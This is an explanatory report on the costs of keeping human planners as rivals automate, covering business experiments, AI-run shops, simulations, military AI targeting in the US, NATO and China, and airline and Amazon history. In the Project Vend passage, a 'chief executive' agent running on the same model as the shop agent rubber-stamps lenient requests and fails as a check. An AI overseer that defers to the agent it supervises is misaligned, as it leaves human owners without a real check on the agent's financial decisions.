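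The experiment produced 2,500 ratings, but they cover only ten business ideas, and five ideas are too few to support general conclusions about successful applicants. Each entrepreneur had also identified a problem worth solving, which may be the hardest part of the plan. Raters scored accepted entrepreneurs' plans about 0.55 standard deviations above those of rejected entrepreneurs, so the choice of entrepreneur made roughly four times as much difference as the choice of drafter. No one invested money in the plans or tried to carry them out.

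Csaszar and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge, a role close to that of a machine critic. Its scores for 138 plans from a start-up competition had a correlation of 0.52 with those of the investors on the panel, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. Investors also disagree with one another, so even an excellent critic would not match them perfectly. A founder could reasonably use such a model to find weak points in a draft before showing it to anyone.

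GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and current models write much better plans. The result is mainly useful as historical evidence that a model now several generations old could already write plans that matched the average applicant's.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a random selection of the owners a GPT-4-based assistant that offered business advice. On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit.

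The average combined very different results for two groups. Owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they acted on.

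The owners decided which of the assistant's suggestions to approve, so their judgment limited how useful it could be. A weak manager who gives up drafting may therefore gain nothing from a machine that drafts well. A better model might make fewer suggestions that can hurt a struggling shop, but the owner still has to pick the ones that suit the shop.

### Who should write first

A firm that wants to keep human drafters needs to know whether people who write drafts and get feedback from a machine do as well as people who edit a machine's drafts. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) compared these two arrangements, using advertisements rather than plans. Experts and non-experts wrote advertising copy in one of three ways. Some worked without AI, some used a language model as a "ghostwriter" that produced the main text for them to work from, and others wrote the text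 themselves and used the model as a "sounding board" that gave them feedback. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on social media and counted the clicks.

The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements and brought them closer to what the experts wrote. The ghostwriter did not significantly help either group, and it made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan analyzed the texts and concluded that people stayed too close to the machine's draft, which is called an anchoring effect. At least in this experiment, the firm would have lost nothing by having people write first.

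Counting clicks is a better test than asking a panel, because real customers decide the result. But an advertisement is a few sentences long, so writing one by hand takes little time, unlike writing a buying plan for 2,000 products. Anchoring does harm only when the machine's draft is worse than what the person would have written. These were early language models, and if a newer one writes better copy than the experts do, staying close to its draft becomes an advantage.

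Research on scientific writing suggests that editing seldom undoes the effect of the first draft. In the experiment *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers editing paper abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters when an AI had written the abstract than when a person had, and the less experienced researchers seemed to take the AI's fluency for quality. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that AI abstracts began with better structure but worse overall coherence than human ones, and that these differences remained after an average of 300 edits per abstract. An approver who spends an afternoon editing a machine's business plan may likewise end up with a plan that is still mostly the machine's.

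A person can also draft first and then see a machine's version. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tested this at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They built a model of each salesperson from that person's past prices. When a salesperson quoted a price, the software showed the price their model produced, and they could then change the quote. Showing the model's price raised profit on those quotes by roughly a tenth.

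The models had learned everything from the salespeople, so they knew nothing about the market that the salespeople didn't. The gain probably came from consistency, since people price the same job differently from one day to the next. Some of the advantage of machine drafting may also come from consistency, and an organization that still uses human drafters can get that part without replacing them.

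### Businesses run by AI agents

Since 2025, several companies have gone further and let an AI agent plan and run a business. Anthropic first put its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models and better tools. Weeks with a negative profit margin almost disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the agent follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions, but this agent granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses,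 so the chief executive was a poor check on the first agent. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. People also had to stock the shelves and rescue the agents from awkward situations.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, has since opened businesses to the public. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. *When an AI agent opens a new store*, an article for shop owners, puts its early revenue at $2,000. Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, says in the article that Luna can do each task individually but that turning a profit may need "something more strategic". The shop was losing money fast by September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to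 San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April has also struggled. Its AI agent, Mona, hires the staff and manages the stock, and people make the coffee. AP reported early on that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending was on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

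These cases are poor evidence about human drafters because none of them has a human comparison. Many cafés run by people fail, and no one ran an identical café with a human manager. The cases do show that an agent can keep a small business running for months without making a profit.

Simulations allow fairer comparisons. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents a simulated network of 20 vending machines for 180 days. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan, chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock and paid for every visit to refill a machine. The paper compared the agents with a program that followed standard stock-control formulas.

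The formulas finished with about 211,000 yuan. Four of the five agents did worse, averaging between 92,000 and 148,000. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 309,000 and beat the formulas in all three of its runs. Based on figures from Shi and colleagues, its computing cost about $240 a run, and it earned roughly $14,000 more than the formulas. A firm would hardly notice that cost unless its sales were as low as the Stockholm café's.

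The weaker agents made mistakes that a human stock manager would probably catch. One of them, Kimi K3, kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products. It bought another 80 units of one that wasn't selling when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. The simulated customers are only partly realistic. Their tastes come from real sales records, but the researchers chose how strongly the customers react to prices and did not check this against real behaviour.

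*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests both people and AI agents in a simulation of a company's finance department, whereas AutoVend has no human players. Two finance professionals, one with over eight years of experience and the other with over 14, kept the company solvent every time and scored $152.2 million. The best AI agent scored $78.8 million, and the company survived to the end in only 16% of all the AI trials.

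That gap is large, but it is based on only two people. The best of the 11 models was Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, which suggests that general ability did not improve scores in the usual way. The test also dates from March 2026, and only months later AutoVend showed how far ahead of the rest the best agent can be. Nobody seems to have given the strongest current models and a group of experienced managers the same simulated company. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a similar test for chief executives, leaves the human comparison to future work.

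### From a cost to a competitive disadvantage

An experiment inside one firm can measure what human drafting costs that firm, but not whether a rival can exploit that cost. In the car-parts trial, the stores that followed the buyers and those that followed the tool belonged to the same chain, and no competitor changed its plans in response. A rival would have to use its own higher profits to turn the holdout's 5.77% into lost customers, such as by cutting prices or opening a shop nearby.

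Rivals' automation could even make the buyers' overrides less costly. If a shop doesn't have the part a driver needs, the driver will usually go elsewhere rather than wait. A chain that follows the tool's recommendations stocks fewer slow-selling parts and loses some of those drivers. A holdout that still stocks the parts could pick up the sales, and there would be more of them as more rivals automate.

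Competition could put start-up applicants who refuse a machine's help at a greater disadvantage than the experiment suggests. The raters judged each plan separately and could recommend as many as they liked, but a real accelerator has a limited number of places. If most of the weaker applicants let a machine improve their plans, an applicant who didn't would face a higher standard with the same plan as before and fall behind the machine users, even though they would gain little over one another.

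*CEO Arena* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because its simulated companies compete in the same market. Eight language models and one fixed-rule program ran companies for 500 days, in 27 markets with varying line-ups. The fixed-rule company ranked fourth of the nine on average score and never went bankrupt in 24 runs, even against rivals with far more sophisticated planners.

A set of fixed rules is not a human planner, and it did poorly, with a negative average score. The simulation is also too short to reveal a slow decline, because a company that shrank by 5% a year relative to its rivals would still be about 93% of their size after 500 days.

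## What armed forces are doing as rivals automate planning

Several armed forces are automating parts of their planning, although they cannot test a new method in half of their battles as a retailer can in half of its shops. The United States has explained its reasons most openly. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the whole US military to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out the order in a six-page memorandum that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

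### Pressure from inside the force

Hegseth writes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He does not define that phrase in the memorandum or estimate how large any of these risks are. In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues what people want it to, but in a large bureaucracy it can mean that offices agree with each other. Hegseth may be accepting planning software that sometimes gets its commander's intent wrong, or only some disagreement between offices.

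The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly seven priority projects deploy their software and how long their operational cycles take, and report the results monthly. Officers can shorten a cycle by rushing their checks, and the cycle time doesn't reflect the mistakes they miss. The office must also measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those figures. Usage is easy to count, but the effect on a mission is hard to measure in peacetime. Project leaders therefore have a reason to push their software even for plans that people could write just as well.

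A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth names testing and certification rules among the obstacles to remove. If the department had its own rule requiring people to draft certain plans, the board could waive it. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) says officials can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise the department's directives without asking Congress.

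Hegseth also wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Newer models should write better plans, but an approver who has learned where one model tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for the next.

Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI go to the department's budget analysts, who will review their funding. A commander could probably pass that review by having AI manage the supplies or play the enemy while people write the plan. The memorandum doesn't ban human drafting, but it makes human drafters harder to keep, even though no battle has yet shown whether they are a disadvantage.

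Hegseth gave senators a similar reason in the spring. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," he said, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). He named targeting cycles as one place where AI gives an advantage.

### Agent Network and Thunderforge

Of the seven projects, Agent Network has the most to do with planning. Under the memorandum, it covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). The department launched it in June 2026 with the regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

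According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department promises that the software will not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders will stay in charge of every decision.

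That promise guarantees that a human will approve plans, but not that a human will draft them. A commander who picks one of four machine-written options has still made the decision. Officers can add a fifth, but they would need to work quickly because the software may revise the other four before they finish. The announcement doesn't define "option", which could mean a full course of action or just a suggestion to send a drone for a closer look, which is hardly a plan.

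The department says testing will continue throughout development and fielding, but it gives no error rate. The Air Force's trials showed that fast plans can still be faulty, so Agent Network's speed is little evidence that its plans are good.

Thunderforge is meant for slower and larger plans. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract for a prototype that would combine Scale AI's agents with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive it first. Its intended uses include developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre of war, and strategic assessment (Defense One, 2025).

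Thunderforge's leader, Bryce Goodman, said the programme would let decision-makers "operate at the pace required for emerging conflicts", according to Lovelace (2025). Speed is a weaker argument here than for a brigade under attack, because drafting seldom delays a campaign. The better argument may be that planners could consider more alternatives. Lovelace also reports that the agents would run simulated war games and refine proposed courses of action. If staff officers propose them, Thunderforge would be closer to a tool for critiquing plans than one for drafting them.

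There is little public evidence of how much the two commands rely on Thunderforge. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in May 2026, lists many of the Pentagon's AI projects, including a new one for AI agents at European Command, but not Thunderforge. The omission doesn't mean the project failed, because Cameron Stanley runs the Chief Digital and AI Office and Thunderforge belongs to a different part of the Pentagon. The Thunderforge contract is good evidence that the Pentagon wants machines to help with campaign plans, but it does little to show that they already do.

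### Maven, from drone video to NATO headquarters

Project Maven, which has far more users, began in 2017 with the narrow task of spotting objects in drone video. Stanley recalls that analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching the video, and that Maven's software alerted them when something of interest appeared. The analysts still worked with PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens, so finding objects faster did not help as much as the team had hoped. Maven's engineers embedded with military units and built tools for the rest of the work.

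Palantir's Maven Smart System now has more than 50,000 users and gives front-line operators and the president access to the same information. Its history fits the idea that automating one step creates pressure to automate the next. In this case, the pressure came from the team's own bottlenecks, and Stanley does not mention any rival with a faster system.

NATO adopted Maven in 2025. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO's operational headquarters would start using the system within 30 days, despite disputes between Washington and its allies over tariffs and Ukraine. American commands around the world already shared planning data through Maven. An allied staff that plans in a different system may find it hard to work with those commands, so allies as well as rivals can create pressure to automate.

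NATO installed the software faster than it learned to use it. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, told Janes that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical capability on 22 June and was cleared to run on the alliance's classified network. It can work with models from several companies, including France's Mistral, which makes NATO slightly less dependent on American ones.

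*Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that some 550 people used Maven at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs major exercises. NATO describes a 2026 exercise in which the software helped write the script and automated the opposing force's responses. Neither task involves writing NATO's own plan. Playing the enemy is one role of a machine critic, and human planners can benefit from it without giving up any drafting.

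### Target lists in the Iran campaign

The 2026 American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was a much harder test. A target list is central to any plan for air strikes, so it matters who drafts it.

American officials have confirmed that they used AI to speed up this work. Stanley told the House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Cooper added that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

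Just Security cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. That is about one every 86 seconds. The rate shows that the system as a whole had become very fast, but not how much attention each target received, because many officers work at once and a force about to attack has usually prepared many of its targets in advance. For example, a hundred officers working ten-hour shifts could give each of 1,000 targets a full hour.

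Stanley says that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours, but the statement defines neither measure. If the first refers to one step, such as searching through intelligence, and the second to the whole process, other work still takes hours after the software has finished. That work would again be the bottleneck, and an officer who spent ten minutes on a draft would add little to the total time.

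No official has said publicly that software drafted the target lists. The strongest claim comes from Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, who says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department used AI heavily to plan strikes in the war. He says planners used to ask software how to destroy a given target, and now ask it what to attack, what to attack it with, and how to put the whole sequence together. If he is right, software was drafting both the concept and the detail of some strikes. But Clark is an outside expert, and he gave no example of a strike that software had planned.

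Even the legislators who oversee the military know little about how it uses AI, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Defense Department said it could not determine whether AI had played any part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If the department can't tell afterwards whether software was involved in a strike, it would also struggle to prove that people drafted a plan, or to enforce a rule requiring them to.

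The deadliest known error of the Iran campaign was a strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Common Dreams reports that the *New York Times* found it was an American targeting mistake, and that the school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door. This does not show that AI chose the target, and blame can be hard to assign because a person working from an old record could easily have made the same mistake. But an approver who sees only a tidy entry on a long list has little reason to ask how old the record is.

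Critics made a similar argument to Congress on 16 September. Witnesses doubted that human approval was enough to keep people in control, because AI now does more to identify and recommend targets and leaves people less time to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* probably refers to the same hearing. It lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other research bodies.

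Several of these organisations campaign for limits on military AI, so their doubts are expected. But their argument doesn't depend on their politics, because a fast drafter can produce more options than a slow approver can review. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. An approver can easily miss such a judgment in a finished draft.

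Clark also sees a loss of checking when software drafts plans. Usually, many planners with different expertise check one another's work as they draft. Software may take the same factors into account, but people can hardly see how it reached its answer. A single approver at the end then has to replace all the checking that planners used to do along the way.

### What is known about China

American officials often justify their haste by pointing to China. China keeps secret how far the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has deployed AI, so most of the evidence comes from procurement notices, patents and research papers.

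The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices on a PLA website over six months of 2025 requesting tools built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The site carries around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months at that rate. Jamestown accepts that the DeepSeek notices are few but thinks the repeated requests for one company's models are significant. Reuters, in an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, saw a dozen such notices but could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents. The number of projects could also be higher than the notices suggest, since an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret ones.

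PLA researchers imagine using DeepSeek throughout the chain of command, from sensors to commanders' decisions. They like it partly because it can run on Chinese chips that are less advanced than the best foreign ones. But in their own tests, one compact version sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and a larger version was too big for small autonomous vehicles. Evaluators also complained that response times were uneven and samples were too small to support firm conclusions. American trials of planning software have had some of the same problems.

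In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China announced that a system based on DeepSeek could process 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a team of human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.

The first press accounts said the system generated the scenarios, whereas Reuters reported that it assesses them. A program can generate thousands of scenarios simply by varying the terrain, the weather and the number of tanks. Assessing a scenario means working out what is likely to happen in it, which is useful to a planner but takes much more work to do well. Neither task amounts to drafting a plan, because someone still has to decide what their own side should do.

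The numbers also look odd. Dividing 48 hours among 10,000 scenarios gives the human team about 17 seconds for each. In the Air Force's third trial, crews needed about 19 minutes to write courses of action for a single problem. No staff could seriously assess a battle in 17 seconds, so the human figure is probably an estimate for a much simpler task, or just a round number. The machine would have to process about 208 scenarios a second. That is believable for a simple simulation, or for many copies of a model running in parallel, but it suggests that the system does very little computation for each scenario. The researchers may well have built something useful, but their comparison doesn't measure how much faster a Chinese headquarters can plan.

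Chinese military writing does not call for removing commanders. Jamestown reports that institutions supporting DeepSeek also want oversight that preserves human authority, and that some analysts worry about chains of automated reasoning nobody can follow. China's defence leaders have publicly promised to keep people in control of weapons.

Research papers and political promises are weaker evidence than doctrine, the official guidance on how a staff should plan. Like the American promises, they also don't specify whether a human must draft the plan. A Chinese commander who approved a plan written entirely by DeepSeek would keep human authority in the sense that most of these writers seem to mean.

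### How a claim about a rival adds to the pressure

An unverified claim can change a rival's behaviour even if it is false. In the stag hunt, with the payoffs used earlier, a side should keep its human drafters only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose American planners put that chance at 75%, and then read that a Chinese system does two days' work in 48 seconds. If this lowers their estimate to 60%, they should automate, although nothing in China's headquarters has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the news would make no difference, because they would automate whatever they expected China to do.

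It is hard to show that this has happened. The January memorandum mentions adversaries and a race but does not name China or cite any foreign planning system. Hegseth could have issued his order out of enthusiasm for the technology, or out of pride in an American lead that the memorandum says the military must build on.

Stanley's statement cites experts' estimates that the Chinese state has invested between $150 billion and $300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated American federal spending. Earlier in the statement, Stanley puts American companies' spending on AI infrastructure above $400 billion in 2025 alone. Leaving out private money makes the United States seem much further behind than it is. Spending on data centres is also weak evidence of who is drafting plans in a Chinese headquarters.

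American announcements can have the same effect in China. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, American policy shows a persistent emphasis on deploying AI quickly, and more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, within five months of its launch. Many of them may have used it only for routine tasks such as writing emails. But a Chinese official seeking money for planning software could quote the figure without mentioning that, much as an American official could quote the 48 seconds.

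People on each side also have reasons to exaggerate their progress. Researchers want grants, companies want contracts, and governments want to deter their enemies. An honest account of a planning tool's failures would reduce the pressure on rivals, but the people who could give it have little to gain from doing so.

Even if a rival really has automated its planning, that might matter less than it seems. The strategist M.L.R. Smith points out in Military Strategy Magazine that many more organisations can now get sophisticated analysis and plausible courses of action from AI, so the ability to produce them may no longer set experts apart. Two armies with similar software would then gain little advantage over each other by using it to draft plans, though an army that refused to use it might still fall behind. Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, Smith expects the spread of AI to make judgment more important.

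### Staffs that have hardly changed

Competitive pressure has so far changed everyday staff work less than the announcements suggest. In September 2026, eight months after Hegseth's memorandum, Canter compared Pentagon staff officers with their predecessors in 1956. They were still making charts, writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating between offices. GenAI.mil had well over a million users by then, but an officer can ask a chatbot for help and still produce the same paper for the same meeting. Canter wants more automation, which gives him some reason to stress how little has changed, but he is also describing work he has done himself.

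Colonel Arnel David, who leads the introduction of Maven at NATO, says in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that the generals and admirals understand the need for AI, but that officers of David's own rank resist it and would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". David calls this attitude dangerous for an alliance that wants to win future battles. The interview appeared on 30 November 2026, five months after Maven had met all of NATO's technical requirements.

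These officers may distrust machine-written plans or simply prefer the tools they know. Habit tends to fade as older officers retire, but well-founded distrust could grow with experience. The military scholar Paul Lushenko told Small Wars Journal that service members and the public both believe people should oversee tools like Maven. That belief concerns who approves a plan, so an officer could hold it and still be happy to let a machine write the first draft.

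Officers who like the technology may still choose to do part of the planning themselves. In one brigade, the plans officer talked through a defence at the map while software turned the transcript into a draft order. Three of the brigade's officers report in an account for the Modern War Institute that its staff produced three complete orders during a training rotation, each in about 23 hours, which is faster than most brigades manage there. If a headquarters plans for 23 hours and follows the Army's rule of using no more than a third of the available time, its battalions have at least 46 hours to prepare.

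The software picked out tasks and deadlines from the division's order, drafted parts of the mission analysis, and kept timelines and tables consistent as the plan changed. The brigade's executive officer also had it generate difficult questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early. But the plans officer, the operations officer and the commander developed the courses of action themselves, at the map.

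The brigade gained speed by automating the work around human drafting, while people still decided what the plan was. The 23 hours have no proper comparison because no similar staff planned the same operations without AI. The account also comes from the officers who introduced the tools. It is still some of the best evidence that a force can plan faster without handing the plan's concept over to AI.

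The software also made errors that would have been serious in battle. It got unit names wrong, reversed the order of lines on the map, invented names for boundaries that did not exist, and misjudged travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. An hour's delay in a company's arrival can cancel everything the staff gained by drafting quickly. The section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything, and knowing the plan must have helped. Officers who had not worked out the concept themselves might have missed the reversed lines.

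The three officers warn that the brigade would lose its advantage in tempo if Russian or Chinese staffs adopted AI faster or more effectively. But they think the advantage will go mainly to the force that learns to govern AI better, and that a brigade that adopts AI without good checking is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. They want units to write limits on machine authorship into their procedures now, before they face the pressure of a real operation.

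### Smaller staffs and the need for spare people

Armies also have a reason besides speed to automate planning. A large headquarters is easy to find because it takes up space and gives off a lot of radio signals. Richards and Arrington argue that AI could allow smaller, more expert staffs, which could spread out and hide more easily. A force that keeps every human planner may therefore be easier to find and attack, even if it plans just as well and as quickly as its enemy.

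Richards and Arrington would make most of the cuts among people who gather and combine information, and largely keep the part of the headquarters that coordinates this work and answers for it. A natural place to start is the "running estimate", each section's up-to-date assessment of, say, fuel or enemy strength. Starting there would still take some work away from human drafters, because the officer who has followed the fuel figures all week is often the one who sees that a plan won't work.

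Richards and Arrington also warn against cutting staff too far. If only one officer can write the supply plan, a 10% chance of losing that officer in a battle is also a 10% chance that nobody will be left to write it. If three officers can do it and their risks are independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. A single missile could kill all three if they share a tent, so spare staff protect a headquarters best when they are spread out. Richards and Arrington suggest that the Pentagon test different staff designs at one headquarters before it changes the rest.

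Software can provide some of this redundancy, but it tends to fail everywhere at once when the network goes down. The brigade's tools ran on unclassified systems with a good connection and no enemy trying to cut it. Its officers recommend that staffs practise planning without AI and assume they will lose the connection in war.

People also need practice to stay good at drafting. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants officers to learn to use AI in simulated campaigns, with compulsory reflection periods so that they don't start accepting its advice automatically. A force that did this could let machines draft most of its plans and still have people who could take over. It would have to pay for regular exercises in which staff plan by hand, and under Hegseth's memorandum those exercises are the most likely to face a budget review.

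## What happened to firms whose rivals automated planning

Some companies automated parts of their planning decades ago, so it is possible to see what became of rivals that did not.

### American Airlines and People Express

The best-known case is People Express, a US airline that started flying in 1981 with very low fares. Within five years it was flying to London and had bought another airline, Frontier. By November 1986 it was trying to sell itself to avoid bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Its chief executive, Donald Burr, blamed American Airlines' cheap Ultimate Super Savers fares. Teaching material from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes Burr as saying that People Express made money from the day it started until those fares appeared, and then lost $50 million a month.

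American could match low fares without giving up its high ones because software helped it plan which seats to sell cheaply. If an airline sells too many cheap seats, it has to turn away business travellers who book late and would have paid more, but if it sells too few, it flies with empty seats. American had been researching this problem since the early 1960s, and *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes how it split the problem into three. Overbooking is deciding how many extra tickets to sell because some passengers won't turn up. Discount allocation is deciding how many seats to sell at low fares. Traffic management is deciding which journeys get the seats, since a passenger connecting to a long flight may bring in more revenue than one making a short trip. American's models combined the three decisions to set how many seats to offer at each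 fare.

Littlewood's rule, the simplest form of discount allocation, covers two fares. The airline holds a seat back from discount sale as long as the full fare times the chance of selling the seat at that price is more than the discount fare.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, American's full fare is $200 and People Express charges $80 on the same route. American expects between 1 and 50 full-fare passengers, with every number equally likely. The thirtieth seat it holds for them will sell only if at least 30 appear. The chance of that is 42%, so holding the seat brings in $84 on average. Holding a thirty-first seat would bring in $80 on average, the same as selling it at the discount fare. American should therefore hold 30 seats and sell the other 70 for $80 each.

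This plan lets American advertise its rival's price and, if there are enough bargain hunters to fill the plane, earn $9,860 on average. That is 23% more than the $8,000 it would earn by selling every seat for $80. Refusing to match People Express would earn about $5,100. The plan works only if full-fare passengers can't easily buy the cheap seats, so airlines attach conditions such as having to book weeks ahead.

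American Airlines estimated that revenue management brought in $1.4 billion over three years, and it expected more than $500 million a year afterwards. Robert Crandall, who ran the airline, called it "the single most important technical development in transportation management" since deregulation. But the three years ended in about 1991, well after American's rival People Express had disappeared, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of the money came from that rival.

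People Express had other problems. AirlineGeeks' *Grounded* (2025) describes how the airline's lean system came under strain as it added routes and types of aircraft. Buying Frontier in 1985 brought new debt, staff and complications, and service and punctuality got worse. The consultancy Korn Ferry says the airline expanded far too fast and ran up enormous debt.

People Express made the acquisition in the same year that American introduced its new fares, so we can't tell from the dates which did more damage. In his account, Burr blames a competitor rather than his own decisions. Still, the two explanations are compatible. An airline with little debt might have survived a few bad years while it bought similar software, but one with heavy debt had to keep paying its lenders as its revenue fell. A better test would compare People Express's results on routes where it faced American with its results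 elsewhere.

People Express, which had not automated, did lose, and American's software probably contributed. But People Express relied on simple low fares, so the case did not test the software against skilled human planners. People Express also made other mistakes, such as buying Frontier, in the kinds of planning that people still did at both airlines. By the end of the 1990s, most of the world's major airlines had systems for planning seat sales, but people still decided where to fly and which companies to buy.

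### Amazon takes its buyers' hands off the wheel

Amazon automated much more of a planner's job. Its vendor managers were each responsible for particular suppliers. The manager for the detergent brand Tide, for example, decided how much to put in each warehouse, when it should arrive and what to pay, then negotiated with Tide and placed the order. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, says that in 2012 senior managers began to ask whether people needed to do this work.

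Textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large numbers, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. A team of as many as about 100 scientists tested new formulas by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had done. This test is sensible but imperfect, because sales records don't show how many more units people would have bought if a product hadn't run out.

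At first the managers' ordering tools showed the forecasts as advice, and people still wrote the orders. In 2015 the programme took the name "Hands off the Wheel", and managers were supposed to let the system do the ordering. Senior staff set targets for the share of decisions left entirely to the system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report, managers could easily override the software in the early days but later had to justify doing so, which made them reluctant. Kantrowitz adds that some changes needed approval from the head of a product category.

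Over a few years, Amazon went from having people draft plans with advice from machines to having machines draft them with little human approval. Managers could still override an order, but letting it through was easier.

The car-parts experiment suggests that this could have been good for profits on established products and bad for profits on new ones, where buyers had information that the software lacked. In an example from Bloomberg, a brand might tell its vendor manager about a coming marketing campaign, and the manager would order more than the software had forecast. Amazon later had suppliers propose deals through an online portal, which is one way to get information from them without a conversation. Amazon has not published a comparison of profits with and without the overrides, so the evidence that the software ordered better comes mostly from people who worked there. One of them,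 the former vendor manager Elaine Kwon, called it "a better model" even though the software had taken over much of the interesting part of her job.

Ralf Herbrich, who led Amazon's machine-learning team, says in TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* that the managers who stayed went from deciding how many units to buy to finding out which of the software's inputs were wrong. When the software failed to forecast sales of white socks, Herbrich's team found that Amazon's data contained 58,000 categories of colour, many of them misspellings. Standardising the colours fixed the forecasts. Checking inputs takes a different skill from planning, and a person who has only done the checking may find it hard to write an order if the software fails.

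Many others moved to jobs as product or programme managers, developing new services. One former manager knew of categories whose staff had shrunk from twelve people to three in two years. Amazon says it aimed to reassign people to building new products, not to eliminate jobs. Kantrowitz largely agrees, but Bloomberg reported a rare round of layoffs in 2018 and the departure of several senior executives. Some former retail staff went to work for manufacturers who wanted help selling on Amazon, and Kwon started a company that provides this help.

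Amazon's pressure to automate came mainly from its own growth. Herbrich attributes the change to the company's size, and neither account suggests that Amazon automated because it was losing to a competitor with better software. A vendor manager once handled a few hundred products, so at 300 each, 20 million products would need about 67,000 managers. Most shops don't have that problem. A chain with 5,000 products would need 17 managers and could reasonably keep them.

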